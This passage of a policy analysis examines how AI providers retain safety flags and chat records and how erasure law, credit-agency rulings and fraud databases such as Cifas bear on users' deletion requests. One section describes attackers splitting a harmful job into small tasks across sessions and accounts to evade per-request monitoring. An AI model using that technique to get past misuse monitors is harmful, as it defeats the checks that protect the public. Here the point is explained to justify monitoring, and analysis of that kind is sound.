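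The most useful test for a deletion policy would compare how ChatGPT responds, with and without the summaries, to people who have deleted their chats or turned memory off. An exemption would add little safety if few of these people later raise a serious concern, but it could matter a great deal if people at risk often delete their chats. OpenAI's overall averages don't show which is the case.

The notes scored higher for relevance to safety (4.93 out of 5) than for factual accuracy, which averaged 4.34 across more than 4,000 evaluations.

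An average of 4.34 could result from quite different kinds of error. If the scale runs from 1 to 5, about two-thirds of the notes might have scored 4 and the rest 5, so most errors would be small. Or five-sixths might have scored 5 and one-sixth 1, so many people would have a seriously wrong note about them. The difference is important for someone who can't read or correct their own note, but OpenAI hasn't published the spread of scores or explained what a 4 means.

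OpenAI also checked whether the summaries made everyday conversations worse. Users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without them. This is reassuring for everyday requests, such as recipes, but it provides little evidence about users like the novelist. If a note wrongly describes her as interested in killing someone, she would notice only when she asked for help with another murder scene. A useful test would include many users like her and measure how often ChatGPT refuses requests that it would have answered without the summaries.

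### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Anthropic's two-year and seven-year periods begin when its software flags something as suspicious. Since 9 June 2026, the company has also required business customers who use its most capable models to let it keep all their prompts and the models' replies for a month, even if nothing is flagged.

The rule applies to what Anthropic calls covered models. In November 2026, these were three versions of Claude Mythos, which only approved partners can use, and three of Claude Fable, which is generally available. In the first two versions, Mythos and Fable share an underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards, particularly for cybersecurity and biology.

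The change mainly affected organisations with zero data retention, because Anthropic already stored the chats of people on its consumer plans. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026), a business that uses the API can turn storage on for one workspace, use the new models there, and keep zero data retention in its others. It can also keep using older models without storage. If it uses Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud service, the stored data stays with that provider.

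A flag, a safety investigation or a legal obligation can turn the month of storage into a much longer period.

Anthropic wants to compare requests over time because a group of attackers might split a job into small tasks across several sessions and accounts, so that no single request looks alarming. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds the example of a bank employee's stolen login. Each request may look like normal work, and the theft shows only when the account's activity changes. Software that discarded each request after examining it would have no earlier requests to compare with new ones.

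This is a good argument for keeping data briefly, at least for models that could help with serious attacks. It is a much weaker argument for keeping a flagged chat for two years, because the comparison Anthropic describes uses recent activity. It also has little to do with the woman who wrote about suicide, whose earlier messages matter for what they reveal about her, not as part of a coordinated campaign. Anthropic's explanation of the rule cites substantial evidence of attempted misuse, from fraud to sophisticated cyberattacks, but gives no figure for how many cases the company could have detected only with stored data.

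The 30-day retention period also causes problems for businesses that must keep information confidential. Anthropic says customers generally understood the reason for the rule, but that many, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models with data retention. It worked on an alternative with more than 100 of them, including a group that represents the security chiefs of the largest US banks.

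Anthropic introduced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards at the start of September 2026 together with Fable 5.1, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). The data still exists for a period, but customers can keep it in their own cloud storage, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's software searches recent activity for signs of serious misuse and sends its flags to the customer. Anthropic doesn't charge for the service, but customers pay their cloud provider for the storage.

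Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from autumn 2026. In the meantime, it offers zero data retention to customers it considers eligible, so they can use the Fable models for internal business applications without the 30 days of storage that businesses must otherwise accept. By late November, the offer included Fable 5.2, released that month. Anthropic can withdraw the arrangement, and its real-time classifiers still check every request.

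The exception weakens any claim that the company must always store the data itself. Anthropic is willing to do without the stored data for a while when the customer is a known business with an internal use, and later to let that customer hold it. Consumers, even those who pay for Claude, can delete a chat but can't keep flagged material in storage that only they control.

Other companies have made different choices for their business customers. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts Anthropic's rule with OpenAI's plan to detect patterns across interactions without keeping customers' content. Microsoft monitors the workplace version of Copilot for abuse in real time, without standing access to customer data, and has opted that service out of human review. If Anthropic is right about attacks spread over many sessions, Microsoft's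 real-time checks could miss some of them. But an office assistant that summarises meetings may be less useful to attackers than direct access to a company's most capable model.

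## What the right to erasure covers

Users in the EU can challenge how long a company keeps a safety record. Article 17 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) gives people a right to have their personal data erased on certain grounds, with some exceptions. None of the exceptions is for safety or fraud. To keep a safety record after the user asks for erasure, a provider usually has to show that it still needs the data and that its reasons for keeping them outweigh the user's interests, so that no ground for erasure applies.

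### How a request works

The user doesn't need to cite the law. Mantelero (2026), in *One-Stop-Shop thematic case digest*, reviewed European regulators' decisions in cross-border cases, including 551 on erasure and 80 on the right to object. In one case, a bank's customer complained about marketing emails and asked for a guarantee that it would not happen again, and this counted as a legal objection.

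"Delete everything you hold about me" should therefore count as an erasure request. Deleting a single chat is less clear, because the user may only be tidying the list and may not know that a flag exists.

The company has one month to respond, and can take two more if the request is complex. If it refuses, it must explain why and tell the user how to complain to a regulator or go to court.

The user needs at least one of six grounds.

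| Ground in Article 17(1) | Example for a safety record |
|---|---|
| (a) The company no longer needs the data for its original purpose | A reviewer has cleared the flag |
| (b) The user withdraws consent, and the company has no other legal basis | The user had agreed to notes about their mental health |
| (c) The user objects, and the company has no overriding legitimate grounds | The user explains why a flag is misleading |
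| (d) The company processed the data unlawfully | The company kept health data that the law did not let it keep |
| (e) EU or national law requires erasure | A law sets a maximum storage period |
| (f) An online service collected the data from a child on the basis of consent | A teenager agreed to the use of their chats |

Mantelero notes that Article 17 also requires a company to erase data without being asked once a ground for erasure applies. A provider that clears one of the novelist's flags should therefore delete the flag, even if she never learns it existed.

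### Why the exceptions rarely help

Even if a ground for erasure applies, the company can keep data that it needs for one of the five purposes in Article 17(3). These are freedom of expression and information; meeting a legal obligation or carrying out a public task; public health; archiving, research or statistics; and legal claims.

The legal obligation must come from EU or member state law, so a duty under US law is not enough by itself. Regulators in Malta have required companies that refuse erasure to name the specific law they rely on. A public task needs a basis in law too, which a company running a chat assistant would not normally have.

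The public health exception covers matters such as epidemics, as well as care by professionals who owe their patients secrecy. Clinics can use it, but an AI provider would struggle to. The research exception might let a provider keep flagged chats to study how its classifiers fail, if erasing them would seriously damage the research. It would not let the provider use those chats to decide how to treat a particular user.

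Legal claims are the most promising exception for a provider. If a banned user sues, the company can keep the evidence it needs to defend itself, but it can't keep everything in case somebody sues. A court in Karlsruhe, Germany, ruled in January 2025 that an abstract chance of lawsuits did not justify a platform keeping data on a closed incident. A Danish company argued that it had to keep a customer's account active for two years so the customer could complain about a faulty product. The regulator disagreed because customers can complain by email or telephone.

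Article 23 lets member states add their own limits to the right to erasure for purposes that include preventing crime, and Ireland has done so. In *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*, Ireland's Data Protection Commission points to section 60 of the Data Protection Act 2018, which restricts the right where this is necessary and proportionate for purposes that include preventing and detecting crime. Irish law matters here because OpenAI and several other technology companies run their European business from Ireland. A provider might use section 60 to keep the record of the man who described an attack. It could hardly do so for the woman who wrote about suicide, since she was not planning a crime.

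### Weighing the company's reasons against the user's

According to recital 47, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles in the European Union's *GDPR recitals and articles* (2017), a company has a legitimate interest in processing data strictly necessary to prevent fraud. That gives the company a reason to hold the data in the first place, but the user can still challenge it.

A company that relies on legitimate interests must meet three conditions. It must have a legitimate interest, it must need the data to pursue that interest, and the user's interests and rights must not outweigh it. Protecting people from violence easily meets the first condition. The second is harder to meet, because the company has to consider whether less data would be enough. It may need a banned user's phone number to recognise him, for instance, but not everything he wrote.

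Article 21 lets the user object for reasons to do with their particular situation. The company must then stop using the data unless it can demonstrate "compelling legitimate grounds" that override the user's interests, or needs the data for legal claims. If the novelist objects and explains that she writes crime fiction, "We keep flags to protect the public" would be a poor answer, because the company could say the same about every flagged user.

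The right to object under Article 21 applies only if the company relies on legitimate interests or a public task. A company can also process data to protect someone's vital interests, such as their life, and the user can't object to that. But this basis suits emergencies, and a company would struggle to rely on it once the emergency is over.

Companies sometimes win disputes over erasure. In a Swedish case that Mantelero describes, a media company stored a unique identifier for each customer's means of payment to stop people from repeatedly signing up for free trials. A customer asked for erasure, but the regulator decided that the company's interest in preventing payment fraud prevailed. Like a ban record, the identifier reveals little about the person and has one narrow purpose. The decision therefore supports a provider's case for keeping a banned user's phone number more than its case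 for keeping the user's conversations.

#### The SCHUFA ruling on retention

In December 2023, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, considered how long a company can keep damaging information. The case involved SCHUFA, a private German credit agency. According to Thomas Helbing's summary of the judgment, two people had gone through insolvency proceedings that released them from their remaining debts. The public register removed its entries about this after six months, but SCHUFA kept the same information for three years, and both people asked SCHUFA to erase it.

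The Court decided that SCHUFA's longer storage broke the GDPR, as it announced in *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023). Releasing people from their debts is meant to let them take part in economic life again, and German law let the public see the information for six months. After that, lenders' interest in knowing about the insolvency no longer outweighed the person's own interests. SCHUFA had followed an industry code of conduct that a regulator had approved, but this did not make the storage lawful.

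The Court left the German court to decide whether SCHUFA could hold its own copy during the first six months. According to JD Supra, even if this was allowed, a person who objected would have a right to erasure unless SCHUFA had overriding grounds for an exception.

An AI company therefore can't answer an objection just by citing its standard retention period. If a user asks Anthropic to erase a score after two years, Anthropic needs a better reason to keep it than its seven-year limit. The ruling also suggests that the woman's recovery should count in her favour, much as release from debt did for the complainants against SCHUFA.

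The comparison is imperfect because the Court could rely on a six-month period set by German law, while no legislature has set a period for flags on a chat. A threat to someone's life is also a stronger reason to keep data than a lender's risk of losing money.

### Health data, offences and new purposes

Article 9 prohibits companies from processing health data, even if they have a legitimate interest, unless a specific exception applies, such as the user's explicit consent. The exception for vital interests applies only if the person is physically or legally unable to consent. The one for substantial public interest needs a basis in EU or national law.

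The Court of Justice interprets health data broadly. In 2024, it decided that the category can include a customer's online orders for pharmacy medicines, even when the medicines need no prescription. A note that someone has had suicidal thoughts reveals far more about their health than such an order.

Article 10 restricts the processing of data on criminal convictions and offences. A private company can process such data only under the control of an official authority, or if EU or national law authorises the processing and provides safeguards. A label such as "violent threat" may accuse the user of a crime, though he has not been convicted of anything. In cases about suspected fraudsters, courts have considered how far Article 10 covers mere suspicion.

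If a provider wants to use old data for a new purpose, Article 6(4) requires that purpose to be compatible with the original one, unless the user consents or a law allows the new use. The provider has to consider how closely the purposes are related, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data are, how the new use could affect the user, and safeguards such as encryption or pseudonymisation.

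Suppose an assistant remembers that a user takes antidepressants so that it can warn her about drug interactions. Using that memory to estimate her risk of suicide would be a new purpose, and it would involve sensitive data and could have serious consequences. If the provider told users from the start that it processes chats for safety, the purpose would not be new, but the provider would still need an Article 9 exception. Reporting a crime is easier to justify because, under recital 50, a company has a legitimate interest in telling the authorities about possible crimes or threats to public security in individual cases.

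### Restricting a record

Article 18 lets a user demand that the company restrict a record, meaning that it keeps the data but stops most uses of them. The user can do this while the company checks data they say are inaccurate, or while it considers their objection. They can also choose restriction over erasure if the company processed the data unlawfully, or if they need the data for a legal claim.

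The company can still store a restricted record, but it can use the record in other ways only with the user's consent, for legal claims, to protect another person's rights, or for important reasons of public interest.

This distinguishes between protecting other people and protecting users from themselves. If the man objects to his record and then threatens a colleague while the provider is considering the objection, the provider can use the record to protect the colleague. If the woman objects to hers, the provider would find it much harder to justify using it to change how the assistant answers her, because that would protect only her.

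If a ground for erasure applies and no exception does, the company has to erase the record, however securely it could store it. It generally can't restrict the record instead.

### Decisions made by software

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that software makes alone, if the decision has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree. Exceptions apply to decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person has explicitly consented to. If the decision relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result. If the decision uses health data, the company needs suitable safeguards and either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

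The Court of Justice interpreted this article in a second SCHUFA case, decided the same day. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* describes how a bank rejected a consumer's credit application because of a score SCHUFA had produced. The Court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision, because the bank relied on it heavily.

By the same reasoning, a provider couldn't avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve every ban that its software recommends. The reviewer would have to read the conversation and be free to disagree. IAPP's *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings* warns against reading the case too broadly, since the score at issue carried great weight and could significantly affect people.

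Many uses of a safety record would not meet that standard. A slightly more cautious reply about knives probably doesn't affect the novelist as seriously as losing a loan would. Reporting her to the police or closing an account she needs for work might.

### The three users' requests

The provider has its strongest case against the man who described an attack. Once a reviewer has confirmed the violation, the provider can argue that it still needs his phone number to recognise him, and that the danger to other people outweighs his objection. It would also have to deal with Article 10, perhaps by relying on a national law that lets companies process data about offences.

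That argument covers only the data that serve the purpose. The provider would need a separate reason to keep the whole conversation, which might also include details about his marriage. It might have such a reason if he challenged the ban in court. It would also have to review from time to time whether it still needs the ban record.

The novelist can dispute her flag, and the provider must restrict its use while checking. If a reviewer clears the flag, the provider no longer needs it and should delete it. The provider would struggle to justify keeping old flags to detect patterns when the software keeps making the same mistake about her fiction. She may want the provider to keep a note that she writes crime novels, which it could do with her consent, and she could withdraw that consent later.

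The woman who wrote about suicide a year ago has the best claim to erasure, even if the record could help her in another crisis. The provider can't rely on a legitimate interest alone, because the record is health data. She can consent, so the exception for vital interests doesn't apply. If she gave explicit consent, she can withdraw it. The provider would then need a law that allows it to keep the record, or a legal claim that the record is relevant to.

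OpenAI also needs an Article 9 exception in the EU when ChatGPT uses safety-related context about a user's mental health after the user has turned memory off, even if the user has not asked for erasure. Exempting records of self-harm from erasure would therefore probably require explicit consent or specific legislation, while a narrow exemption for threats to others might be possible under the existing rules.

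### How companies handle requests

Regulators have found that some companies refuse erasure requests without working through these steps. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, adopted its review of the right to erasure, *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action*, in February 2026. For the review, 32 authorities collected answers from 764 controllers.

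More than a dozen authorities reported problems with the exceptions. Some controllers applied them automatically, without considering the individual request. Others cited a legitimate interest without properly weighing it against the person's interests or documenting how they did so. The EDPB's report discusses these refusals under Article 17(3)(c), the public health exception, possibly confusing it with Article 17(1)(c), where legitimate interests belong.

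Even when controllers had good reason to refuse erasure, some did not restrict the data or separate them from the data in everyday use. At an AI company, for example, staff who answer billing questions might still be able to see a ban record kept to recognise a returning user. The EDPB recommends writing down the reasons for each refusal and involving legal or compliance staff.

Some controllers also treated closing an account as erasure but kept the person's data in their internal systems. Others claimed to have anonymised data but had only masked part of it or replaced names with codes. Removing a user's name from a flagged chat may not anonymise it either.

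The review is less informative about AI companies than its size suggests. The authorities contacted 7,943 controllers, and most did not answer. The respondents included 431 public bodies, about half of them local authorities. Most of the controllers had not received an erasure request in the previous two years. Almost two-thirds of the authorities rated compliance as "average", and those that took enforcement action found that refusals were generally justified.

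#### Canada's investigation of OpenAI

In May 2026, Canada's federal privacy commissioner and the privacy regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta published the results of an investigation of OpenAI that began in 2023. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) concludes that the company did not give people adequate ways to access, correct and delete their personal information.

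The regulators examined GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT when the investigation began. OpenAI retired them in July 2024 and April 2025, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026). The findings on deletion concern information in training data and in ChatGPT's answers, so they don't settle whether OpenAI can keep flags or ban records.

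Canadian privacy laws don't give people an explicit general right to deletion, though Quebec has a limited one for information that is outdated or no longer justified. People can withdraw consent, and companies must not keep information longer than they need it. OpenAI told regulators that it could not remove one person's information from a trained model. It said it could block the information from appearing in answers and filter it out of future training, but only if it could verify that the information belonged to the person asking.

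The findings on access are more relevant to safety records. ChatGPT users could download their data with an export tool, but the files were hard to read, and the regulators could not tell whether they were complete. The tool did not show whether OpenAI had withheld anything, so a user who found no safety flag in the download could not conclude that OpenAI held none. Support staff reviewed a request individually only if the user came back dissatisfied.

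OpenAI also released the models without a finished policy on keeping and deleting personal information. It told the regulators that its 30-day limit for deletion had exceptions for fraud prevention, legal reasons and "other similar purposes". A safety record could fall under that last phrase, but users have no way to tell whether it does.

During the investigation, OpenAI adopted a formal retention policy and a schedule with fixed periods for different kinds of user data. It also promised to make exports easier to read by early November 2026, and to tell users how to challenge an incomplete export. The federal commissioner considered the complaint conditionally resolved. Quebec's regulator still considered OpenAI's retention practices unlawful, mainly because the company had not told users clearly enough that it would keep training data for research and historical reference. The regulators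 in Alberta and British Columbia also considered the case unresolved, because OpenAI had trained its models on data from the internet without valid consent.

### Other laws and proposed changes

The California Consumer Privacy Act makes an exemption much easier to justify. A business can refuse to delete information that it reasonably needs to help ensure "security and integrity", which the law defines to include resisting fraudulent or illegal acts and ensuring people's physical safety. The use must still be proportionate, so a company can't keep everything forever.

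The Californian right is also narrower in scope, because it covers only information that a business collected from the consumer, which includes what the man typed. It may not cover a score that the provider's own software produced, in which case the provider would not need an exception to keep it.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 takes a position between the two. It introduced a list of "recognised legitimate interests", which includes preventing crime and safeguarding children and adults at risk. A company that relies on the list must show that it needs the data, but it doesn't have to weigh its interest against the user's first, and the user can still object.

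The safeguarding rule covers an adult only if they need care and support, face harm, and can't protect themselves because of those needs, so it wouldn't cover everyone who has ever had a crisis. The woman might have met this definition a year ago, but she probably doesn't now that she has recovered. Health data also remain subject to additional conditions in the UK.

The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The European Parliament and the member states' governments could each seek amendments, and both had to agree to the proposal. The Commission's version left the grounds and exceptions in Article 17 unchanged. It would have confirmed that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI systems, but only if people have an unconditional right to object. If that right covered safety records, the man could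 object to his ban record, and the provider could not keep it by showing compelling grounds.

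## Fraud records: kept for a fixed term whatever the customer wants

Banks and retailers keep records of customers they suspect of fraud, and a customer usually can't get one deleted just by asking. In the better systems, the customer can see the record, dispute it and wait for it to expire. An exemption for AI safety records could work the same way, so it matters how well these systems perform and how much they depend on features of fraud that worrying conversations lack.

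### The UK's shared database

Cifas, a non-profit, runs the UK's largest database of fraud risks. Its members include most of the country's banks, credit providers and telecoms companies. These members recorded more than 444,000 cases in 2025, the highest number in any year, according to Cifas' *Fraudscape 2026* (2026).

Suppose a man invents an employer on a loan application. The lender rejects him and files a case in the Cifas database, which can include his name, address, date of birth, job details and the IP address of his device. Two years later he applies for a phone contract, and the phone company finds the case. Cifas' *Information for Consumers* says a member must investigate further rather than reject an applicant solely because of a match. Companies can search the database only if they contribute cases to it.

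Cifas' *National Fraud Database Principles* sets four conditions for filing a case:

1. The member has reasonable grounds to believe that someone committed or attempted a fraud or financial crime.
2. The evidence is clear, relevant and rigorous.
3. The conduct fits one of Cifas's defined case types.
4. The member has rejected the application, or withdrawn or ended the product, because of the fraud. There are exceptions, for example if the member is obliged to provide the product.

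The fourth condition generally prevents a company from warning others about a suspicion that it wasn't prepared to act on itself.

The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between UK consumers and financial companies, has explained how strong the evidence must be. In *DRN 6276164*, a decision about the bank TSB, it said that "mere suspicion or concern" is not enough. The bank must have evidence that the customer acted deliberately, and must be able to report the conduct to the police with confidence. But in *DRN 6276539*, which concerned a mortgage application and an altered bank statement, it said that the bank doesn't need proof beyond reasonable doubt and that reasonable grounds for suspecting fraud were enough.

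Ombudsmen enforce the line between a mere suspicion and a reasonable one, though it is not obvious. In *DRN 5778011*, the ombudsman, Quinn, told the company behind the payment app Monese to remove a customer's marker (an entry in the database). She suspected that the customer's "friends" were involved in something dishonest, but there wasn't enough evidence that he knew the money he received came from fraud.

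In two Financial Ombudsman Service cases about 16-year-olds, the outcome depended on the evidence. In *DRN 4547547*, a scam victim's money had passed through a boy's account, and he had lied about it to his bank and his father. The ombudsman believed that he wasn't involved in the fraud, and doubted that lying alone could justify a marker. In *DRN 5564238*, the ombudsman was certain that a girl was also lying, but the records of how she had used her account were enough to justify the marker.

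#### How long a marker lasts

Cifas can keep a marker for up to six years from the date the member recorded it. The girl's marker was due to be removed in August 2026 because of her age, but there is otherwise little room for adjustment. The ombudsman in the boy's case noted that he could not ask the bank to shorten the period, because Cifas sets the rules. He could only decide whether the marker was justified. A fixed term is easy to understand, but an ombudsman can't shorten it for a minor fraud.

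Victims of fraud also appear in the database. If a criminal impersonates someone or takes over their account, a Cifas member can record this so that other companies make extra checks. Cifas keeps these victim markers for only 13 months. People who fear that someone may misuse their identity can also request a warning flag, which Cifas calls Protective Registration.

#### How to dispute a marker

Anyone can ask Cifas for a free copy of the data it holds on them, and Cifas must reply within a month. The copy shows which company filed the case, when and why. Cifas' *Disputing information held about you* then directs the person to that company, which has up to eight weeks to give a final answer. If the company refuses to remove the marker, Cifas reviews the case itself, which it aims to do within a month. After that, the person can usually go to the ombudsman. So an innocent person may wait about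 three months before anyone outside the company and Cifas considers their case. Cifas says that most disputes end at the first stage, but that doesn't show how many people won and how many gave up.

People who dispute a marker are much more likely to succeed by arguing that it is wrong than by arguing that it is hurting them. Cifas's *National Fraud Database legitimate interests assessment* says that when the evidence supports a record, it will be "very rare" for Cifas and its members to lack compelling grounds to keep using it. This is Cifas's view of the law, and it leaves little room for personal circumstances. The EU's highest court gave such circumstances more weight in the SCHUFA case on old insolvencies, but that judgment doesn't bind British courts.

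### US bank screening

In the US, ChexSystems and Early Warning Services collect information from banks about closed accounts and supply it to other banks, which use it to decide whether to accept a new customer. A sample report from ChexSystems (2025) lists an account that a bank closed for "suspected fraud activity" with $175.79 unpaid. Early Warning Services' *Sample disclosure* (2019) contains an entry for using or trying to use an account in an "unauthorized or prohibited manner", with a loss of $0.00. Both entries are invented, but they suggest that a bank can report someone on suspicion, or for conduct that caused it no loss.

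ChexSystems keeps what banks report for five years. If the customer pays the debt, the bank must update the entry but doesn't have to remove it. The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 1681c* bars companies like ChexSystems from showing banks most negative information that is more than seven years old, though criminal convictions are exempt. It doesn't limit what the companies can store.

A bank that rejects someone because of a report must tell them which company supplied it. If the person disputes an entry, the company must investigate and correct or delete anything it finds inaccurate or cannot verify, usually within 30 days. A person who loses the dispute can add a short statement, which the company must include in future reports, according to *How do I dispute an error on my checking account consumer report?*, a guide from the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator.

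If the rule on unverifiable information applied to AI providers, they could have to delete a risk score because they had deleted the chat behind it. If the novelist disputed a score after Anthropic had erased the flagged chat, the company could no longer verify the score and would have to delete it.

These rights haven't prevented serious problems. Wu and Plat (2016) criticised both companies in *Account Screening Consumer Reporting Agencies*, written on behalf of a consumer law organisation and a fund that promotes access to banking. They found that the companies had no standard definition of fraud or "account abuse", so banks reported similar events differently and weren't sure how to interpret each other's reports. Victims of identity theft often appeared as the perpetrators. When people complained, the companies and banks often seemed not to investigate properly.

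Banks had set up the system to warn each other about fraudsters, but by 2016 it mostly recorded people who had overdrawn their accounts. Wu and Plat cite a Harvard Business School estimate that fraud caused only 2.5% of account closures and overdrafts caused the rest. Even so, about a quarter of banks automatically rejected anyone with a negative report. The figures are old, and practices may have improved since. Still, AI companies could make the same mistake if records meant for violent threats came to include every breach of their terms.

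### Records that the law requires

Cifas and ChexSystems choose to keep their records, but the EU's 2015 anti-money-laundering directive requires banks to keep copies of customers' identity documents and records of transactions for five years after the customer leaves. Member states can add up to five more years if they consider this necessary and proportionate. The bank must then delete the personal data unless national law provides otherwise. A new EU regulation, which applies from July 2027, keeps the five-year period. Customers cannot have these records erased before the period ends, because the GDPR's right to erasure does not cover data that the law requires a bank to keep.

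A bank that suspects money laundering must report the customer to the national financial intelligence unit. The directive forbids the bank from telling the customer about the report or any ongoing analysis, because a customer who knew could move the money, destroy documents or warn accomplices. Member states can also restrict the right of access to personal data, so that a customer can't discover the report by asking for a copy of their file. But an innocent customer can't correct a mistake in a report they don't know about.

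The same reasoning could justify the provider not telling the man who described an attack that it has reported him to the police, at least while telling him might put his target in danger. It wouldn't justify hiding the novelist's flag from her. Cifas shows people their markers, including who filed them and why, and the database still works. A company can also show someone their record without revealing exactly what triggers one. The Swedish fashion retailer Boozt, for example, publishes its policy on customers who misuse its services but not the precise limits, because it believes organised abusers would adapt to them.

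### Customers who asked for erasure

Three European decisions concern customers who asked a company to delete their data after it had accused them of fraud or misuse. The most detailed resulted from Boozt's policy. The company had blocked a customer because, it said, she complained abnormally often about the quality of its goods. She asked Boozt to delete her data in November 2019, but it kept some for accounting, handling her complaints, defending itself against legal claims, and preventing misuse and fraud.

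In its January 2024 *Final decision pursuant to Article 60 under the General Data Protection Regulation*, the Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection accepted the first three purposes but not the fourth. It found that Boozt had a legitimate interest in preventing misuse and needed the data to maintain and reconsider the block. The authority also thought that, other things being equal, this interest outweighed the customer's interest in privacy and in shopping there again.

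Boozt had also taken precautions. An employee examined the case before the company blocked her, she could ask for a new decision, and only a few staff could see the data. But the company had analysed her purchases over time, which the authority considered a privacy-sensitive form of profiling. Its terms were hard to understand and seemed to cover other kinds of misconduct, so she could not reasonably have expected this. Boozt also had not sufficiently considered milder measures, such as charging her for returns. The authority concluded that Boozt had not shown a legal basis for this use of her data. It reprimanded the company and ordered it to stop, but didn't fine it.

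Apart from the flag itself, the block relied on data that Boozt said accounting law required it to keep for seven years. Under the order, Boozt could still store the customer's purchase history but could no longer use it to block her. A regulator could treat an AI company similarly, for example by letting it keep a conversation for a lawsuit while forbidding the assistant to use it.

Boozt also made a good argument that it needed to keep more than the flag, because if a blocked customer objects, the company needs the original evidence to judge whether the block was right. Deleting the order history and keeping the flag would have protected the customer's privacy but made the flag harder to challenge. The authority agreed that the data were relevant to reconsidering the block.

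Boozt made things worse by wrongly telling the customer in December 2019 that it had deleted all her data. It tried to correct this a week later, but the authority still found a breach, because she couldn't decide whether to challenge storage she didn't know about. An AI provider would make the same mistake if it told a user "We have deleted your data" while keeping a safety flag.

The other two decisions favoured the companies but contained much less reasoning. The first came from Luxembourg's data protection authority, the CNPD. A company had suspended a customer's account in November 2019 because it suspected her claims about returns were fraudulent. According to the complaint, she had repeatedly asked for refunds for missing items. She wanted the company to delete everything it wasn't legally required to keep, including her payment methods and device identifiers. It kept some data to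 protect itself from further fraud.

The CNPD closed the case in March 2025, more than five years after the suspension, and its decision is weak support for an exemption. In *Deliberation No 19/RECL12/2025* (2025), the CNPD considered the company's measures appropriate but didn't specify which data the company kept or for how long, or weigh the company's interests against the customer's. By then the German authority that had passed on the complaint could no longer reach the customer, and the CNPD considered the matter minor.

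The Dutch data protection authority led the remaining case, which followed a customer's complaint in France. A company had deactivated his account for what it considered fraud, and he then asked it to erase his data. It deleted some of the data but kept the rest, including his account identifiers, to prevent him from repeating the fraud and for tax and legal claims. The Dutch authority found no breach, according to a letter the French authority sent him (CNIL, 2024). The letter doesn't give a retention period or describe the evidence of fraud.

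The Dutch-led decision is consistent with the Swedish decision Mantelero describes on free trials and payment identifiers. In both cases the company needed little more than a way to recognise someone, whereas Boozt had also built a profile of its customer's behaviour. This suggests regulators are more willing to accept a ban record than a long history of suspicions. But there are very few decisions, and the Swedish authority stressed that it was judging only the facts of one complaint, not policies like Boozt's in general.

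### The Dutch tax blacklist

The Dutch tax administration's fraud blacklist shows what can happen when an organisation records suspicions without a standard of proof. The Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV), or fraud signalling facility, ran from 2013 to 2020 and listed more than 270,000 people, including minors.

Officials could make an entry without proof of fraud. They recorded "signals", which could be as little as a tip. For some groups, they had instructions to consider a person's nationality or appearance when assessing the risk. People generally didn't know they were on the list, but it could affect how officials treated them. Officials refused to let some of them pay their debts in instalments.

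The Dutch Data Protection Authority fined the tax administration €3.7 million in April 2022. It found that the list had no legal basis and no clearly defined purpose, contained wrong and outdated information, and was poorly secured. The administration had kept entries far too long and had waited more than a year before asking its data protection officer about the risks.

The FSV's records were unreliable even though tax fraud is a defined offence that costs a measurable amount of money. Cifas's rules address several of the FSV's problems by requiring evidence before a member files a case, letting people see their entries and setting an expiry date. An AI provider that keeps every automated flag for years, without review or notice, would be closer to the FSV than to Cifas.

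### How far the comparison applies to AI

The case for keeping an AI user's ban record for a fixed term, even if the user objects, is similar to the case for a Cifas marker. A banned fraudster and the man who described an attack can both try to return under another name, and both would benefit from deleting the record of what they did. Recognising either of them takes only a small amount of data.

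But fraud is a defined act, and it often leaves evidence beyond what the customer says, such as a missing payment or a false document. An ombudsman can check whether money in someone's account came from a scam victim. A worrying conversation may not be followed by any act. If the provider bans a user who then never attacks anyone, nobody can tell whether the ban prevented an attack or the user would never have carried one out. It is therefore much harder for an AI company than for a bank to learn how often its records are wrong.

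Cifas's four conditions give different results for the three users. The man's conversation might be clear evidence, and the provider acted on it by closing his account. But Cifas requires a committed or attempted offence, and describing a plan isn't necessarily one. The provider would need to define its own category, such as a stated intention to attack a particular person, and have a reviewer confirm that the conversation fits it.

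The novelist's flag doesn't meet the first condition, because she neither did nor attempted anything wrong. The woman who wrote about suicide shouldn't be recorded as a suspect either. Her record is closest to a victim marker, which prompts companies to take extra care and expires after 13 months, or to Protective Registration, which people request for themselves. Either would suit her better than a six-year record designed for fraudsters.

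An AI provider has a stronger reason than a retailer to keep a well-founded record, because a missed attack can kill people, while a missed fraud usually causes only a financial loss. But Boozt's customer lost access to only one shop among many, and her data weren't sensitive. A conversation with an AI assistant can reveal far more about a person than a list of returned clothes, so the provider needs a better justification for keeping it.

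## Content moderation records: strikes that expire and bans that persist

Social networks and online marketplaces also keep records of users who break their rules. A strike records a violation by someone who still has an account and usually expires, while a ban record can last much longer. Both resemble safety records, and regulators have had to decide in several cases whether a banned user could make a company delete these records.

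### How strikes expire

When YouTube decides that a video breaks its rules, it removes the video and normally gives the channel a warning the first time and a strike after that. Under its 2025 rules, a strike expired after 90 days, and YouTube closed a channel that received three strikes within 90 days. Deleting the video did not remove the strike. Meta's strikes on Facebook and Instagram lasted a year. Both companies could close an account immediately for the worst violations, such as sharing images of child sexual abuse.

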